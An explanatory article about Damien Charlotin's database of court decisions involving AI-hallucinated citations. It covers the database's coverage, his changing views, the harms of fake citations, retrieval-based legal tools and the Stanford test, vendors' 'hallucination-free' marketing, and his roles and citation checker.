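Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so the database cannot give an error rate. If twice as many lawyers used AI and each made half as many mistakes, the number of cases would stay the same. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) says the 719 cases then listed may have been "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. It adds that courts may be missing others, and that this is what makes hallucinated law dangerous.

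Charlotin has never claimed to measure a rate. He describes the database as a work in progress and says that it doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. In July 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" hallucinations than he had found, because courts and parties often prefer to avoid an embarrassing subject. He later told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered", but that remark is about how serious the problem is, which can't be determined from the database alone.

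Courts may have made some of the missed errors themselves. One of the January 2026 entries concerns a judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, with four fabricated cases. When a judge relies on a fake case, the error may come to light only through an appeal or an outside reader.

The United States accounted for 68 percent of the database's entries in October 2026, which Charlotin attributes to easier access to court information there. A comparison by UNC Law Library gives some idea of how complete the American entries are. In early June 2026, the library searched Lexis and Westlaw for the warnings their editors attach to decisions that discuss hallucinated citations, and compared the results with Charlotin's figures.

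| Collection | Federal | State | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal numbers are close, which suggests that Charlotin finds most of the federal decisions that the research services find. The state numbers are much further apart, so there are probably more state decisions that none of the three has found. State courts also handle most American lawsuits but account for only a third of his American entries, most likely because their decisions are harder to find.

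The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Its inclusion rule is looser than Charlotin's. Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors along with related false citations, and an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Some judgments may account for more than one entry. Comparing Lee's 100 entries with Charlotin's 1,492 American ones therefore can't show which country has the bigger problem.

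They do agree on who is involved. Lee classes 64 percent of his entries as people without a lawyer, 18 percent as lawyers and law firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Nearly half of his entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions. Lee warns that his percentages describe his collection and do not show which group makes more mistakes, and the same applies to Pfefferkorn's. When Lee wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of only two or three in the country and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but he writes that he "was proved wrong."

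## His views and roles in 2026

Robert reported in November 2026 that Charlotin, after nineteen months of collecting hallucinations, does not think they are a major problem. Charlotin said there are not that many cases, and he considers hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". He had sounded more worried a year earlier.

### How his view changed

In July 2025, according to MPR News, Charlotin said that cases were "popping up every day". In September he told Fortune (2025) there was "no denying that we were on an exponential curve". By the end of October he had found at least 490 cases and said the pace was accelerating as more people used AI (The Star, *Mistake-filled legal briefs show the limits of relying on AI tools*, 2025). In December he was adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September. "It's really starting to feel a bit too much," he said (Bloomberg Government,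 *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

He was right about the acceleration. By his published totals, the list grew by about two cases a day between July and September 2025 and by nearly four a day in November and December. From then until October 2026 it grew by about five a day. The acceleration had therefore ended by the time he spoke to Robert, which fits his change of tone.

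His opinion of AI itself barely changed. In the December interview he called it "a positive for the law and for the legal profession" and attributed the errors to an immature technology. He had to get around hallucinations in his own work but thought the efficiency gain was worth it. He also thought AI had improved access to justice, even though many of the fake citations came from people without lawyers.

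In the interview with Fortune, he explained the fake citations by pointing to lawyers' habits. They delegate research, often don't read everything their colleagues collect, and copy strings of citations without checking them. In 2026 he put more weight on the technology. The two explanations are compatible, since an LLM produces the fake citation and careless lawyers let it reach the court. The habits are older than ChatGPT, so a better tool could reduce the errors even if lawyers are no more careful.

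### How much harm a fake citation does

In June 2026 Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer who files hallucinated material is left with credibility "in tatters", but that some still win "because they were right on the merits". In an example from the AFP report, a federal judge in Louisiana found fabricated quotes in a brief that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

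The damage to a lawyer's credibility can last. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, describes a Massachusetts judge who refused in May 2026 to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case. A year earlier, a Wyoming court had sanctioned the lawyer over eight nonexistent cases generated by his firm's in-house AI platform.

Fake citations also waste time, whoever wins the case. Bloomberg Government quotes a New York magistrate judge, Lee Dunst, who found five nonexistent cases in one motion. Dunst had to survey the law on lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered the fake citations.

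Charlotin's "not that many" is a fair description of frequency, because a few thousand decisions are a tiny share of the world's litigation. How serious the problem is also depends on how much harm each case does and on what happens when nobody notices the fakes. When lawyers won despite their hallucinations, the judges had caught the fakes and could disregard them. If a fake citation ever decided a case, the court probably believed it, so the database would normally omit it.

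### Better models or subtler errors

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a February 2026 ruling, Elrod wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating" and that AI's tendency to fabricate arises from the training and structure of the programs. Charlotin agrees about the cause, but while Elrod expected the problem to last because it is built in, he credits better models and tools with most of the decline he has seen since. His quarterly counts so far support his view over hers, though the size of the decline is uncertain because there are decisions he has yet to find.

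Better models are only one possible cause. Lawyers may be checking more carefully after reading about the fines, and judges who are tired of the subject may no longer write about it. The counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The main complication is that the errors may be changing. A *Texas Lawyer* article that Robert links to says subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. Calvert also warns of false claims and quotations that are hard to discover. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a quick skim may not reveal that a real case is cited for the wrong point, because the case may deal with a related area of law.

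Better tools could produce this pattern, because a model that can look up real cases is less likely to invent one but can still misread what it finds. In that case Charlotin would be right that the technology has improved, but his count would overstate the improvement. A growing share of entries he labels "Misrepresented" and a shrinking share he labels "Fabricated" would be partial evidence for this explanation, although courts would still be missing more of the subtle errors.

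A better research tool also would not have prevented some recent incidents. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post on the Cedar Lounge Revolution blog, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Someone searching this way hasn't chosen an AI tool and may not notice that they are using one. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes invented police testimony, which a lawyer who checked only the case citations would have missed.

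### Retrieval and the Stanford test

Legal research companies have mostly relied on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to reduce hallucinations. An ordinary chatbot can answer from patterns it learned in training. With RAG, software first searches a collection of documents, such as a publisher's case law, for relevant passages. The LLM then writes an answer from those passages, usually with links to the sources. This makes invented cases less likely, but the search can return the wrong passages and the LLM can misstate the right ones, so an answer may link to a real case that does not support it.

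According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, companies claimed that RAG let them "avoid" hallucinations but offered no hard evidence and did not define the term precisely. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested such claims on Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison. RAG seemed to improve the answers, but hallucinations persisted at significant levels. UNC Law Library gives the rates as 17 to 33 percent.

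In *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, published in May 2026 on the legal research site LLRX, Charlotin calls the work by Magesh and colleagues "a very nice study" but an "old and outdated" one. He argues that both specialist legal tools and general models are now much better, including at avoiding invented legal material. He adds that the test was behind the technology when it came out, since Magesh and colleagues acknowledged that they had not covered newer models and approaches. He calls people who cite the study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe".

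UNC Law Library did cite it a month later, in the present tense and as a 2025 article. The journal version came out that year, but the preprint dates from May 2024, so the figures look a year newer than they are. Charlotin is right that they no longer describe the products on sale, but he gives no newer rates, so readers can't tell from his article how much the products have improved. He accepts the library's basic point that tools with RAG still hallucinate, and he says it is foolish, too, to claim that models never do.

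In a footnote, he questions whether generated text can ever be "accurate". He thinks that because an LLM works with probabilities, a user who gets a correct answer is lucky, even if the answers are correct 99.9 percent of the time. He calls this a "galaxy-brained take" and concedes that 99.9 percent may be good enough for most uses.

"Lucky" is too strong a word for a result that is right 999 times in 1,000, especially when the model is working from the relevant text. But a tool reliable enough for one careful user can still put many fake cases before the courts, because small error rates add up. If each citation has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has about a 3 percent chance of containing at least one false one. Roughly 300 of every 10,000 such briefs would then contain an error. At 99 percent per citation, the chance for each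 brief rises to about 26 percent.

### What the vendors promised

The rest of the article is about marketing. Lawyers who file hallucinated material often explain that they trusted a vendor, and Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that they increasingly name the product. Charlotin suspected that vendors had first sold their tools as free of hallucinations, then retreated to the slogan "trust but verify" as evidence to the contrary accumulated. He checked by comparing companies' current web pages with older versions saved in the Wayback Machine. He used the Stanford test as the dividing line because companies could no longer easily claim after it that RAG had solved the problem.

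He found the most striking change at LexisNexis. In spring 2024 one of its vice presidents published a blog post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". The company has since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title and deleted the opening paragraph, which repeated the claim, while keeping the post at the same URL. It left the original wording in the Australian version. By January 2025 LexisNexis was promising only to reduce hallucinations.

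In the original post, LexisNexis promised that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that the answers would be perfect. A lawyer could easily miss the difference. One American lawyer quoted the deleted paragraph to a court in his defence, and the court fined him $3,500 and ordered him to inform the bar.

Thomson Reuters had a more mixed record. In August 2023 it bought Casetext, which said on its website that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Writing about Westlaw Precision, Thomson Reuters said "we avoid" hallucinations, but in the same piece it told lawyers to check the sources and treat the results as a starting point. When it later marketed CoCounsel, it spoke of minimising hallucinations and asked users to verify everything.

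Until mid-2024, vLex said its Vincent AI tool drew on its own legal collection "to ensure only real cases and materials are referenced". It then adopted "trust but verify", though in February 2025 it was still contrasting Vincent with general AI tools "prone to hallucination". In *Fletcher*, the lawyer listed both Casetext and vLex among the free case databases she had used. Elrod pointed out that both are generative AI products.

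Harvey did not fit Charlotin's hunch. He found little sign that the company had ever promised output without hallucinations. It had published its hallucination rate, claimed only to have lowered that rate in an August 2024 version, and released a benchmark that October. Among smaller companies, CourtAid claimed in December 2023 to eliminate hallucination. UnlikelyAI was still advertising "hallucination-free" AI in mid-2025, a year after the Stanford test, but has since dropped the phrase.

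Charlotin concluded that his hunch was "not entirely true". The main vendors had been more cautious than he expected, although most had overclaimed and later backed away from those claims, at least implicitly. He linked this to his frequent point that AI is an immature technology and that everyone is still learning what it can do.

He acknowledges that he looked only at written online marketing, and that salespeople and trainers were probably more optimistic, or more reckless. His opening example supports this, since a lawyer who used a product called Eve said the company had given assurances about safeguards in presentations and training sessions. He found too few usable archived pages to draw any conclusions about Legora, another vendor. The method also can't establish why a company rewrote a page. Evidence of hallucinations is a likely reason, but a cautious legal department could have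 asked for the same edit.

### Current roles

Robert's November 2026 profile mentions Charlotin's teaching at HEC Paris and Sciences Po but not his titles there. His CV, the fullest list of his roles, showed both university posts, his arbitration practice and his reporting as current in December 2025. In a 2026 author note for LLRX, he describes himself as an arbitration expert "by day" and a data scientist "by night", and says he lectures "at several places".

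| Role | Work | Latest dated source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HEC Paris | Senior research fellow; teaches legal data analysis | Robert, November 2026, for the teaching; CV, December 2025, for the fellowship |
| Sciences Po | Lecturer | Robert, November 2026 |
| Pelekan Data Consulting | His independent practice: legal advice and work as a tribunal secretary | CV, December 2025; LLRX note, 2026, for arbitration work in general |
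| Investment Arbitration Reporter | Reporting and data products, including a "Topic Tool" | CV, December 2025 |
| AI Hallucination Cases | Maintains the database | Robert, November 2026 |
| *Artificial Authority* | Writes the newsletter | Database page, May 2026 |
| PelAIkan | Developed the citation checker | Database page, May 2026 |

The practice still deals largely with international law. On his CV, Charlotin says he has advised the African Union in two advisory proceedings before the International Court of Justice, one on Palestine and one on climate change. He also advised a Latin American state after the arrest of one of its ambassadors in Africa, and was secretary to a panel in a trade dispute.

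*Artificial Authority* is a weekly Substack newsletter about cases like those in the database and what they mean for legal practice. On the database page, Charlotin also directs readers to a project on AI use in academic papers, without describing it as his own.

### PelAIkan

PelAIkan, which Charlotin developed from the database, automatically checks the references in a document and flags likely hallucinations. He attaches its reports to some database entries as examples and invites readers to contact him for a demonstration.

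He therefore has an interest in demand for such tools, which is likely to grow as lawyers become more afraid of hallucinations. His public statements don't obviously serve that interest. He told the American Bar Association's magazine that there are not that many cases and that the numbers are falling, which is unlikely to frighten lawyers into buying a checker. But the view that hallucinations are mostly a technical issue suits someone who offers a technical remedy, and the LLRX article in which he welcomes the move to "trust but verify" does not mention PelAIkan. Neither point is evidence that he has slanted his findings.

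The connection matters more when the checker's output becomes part of the data. In the Kansas case, for example, PelAIkan flagged the citations, but the court had not established that they were hallucinated. Charlotin links to the tool's reports in the entries, so readers can compare them with the court's decision.
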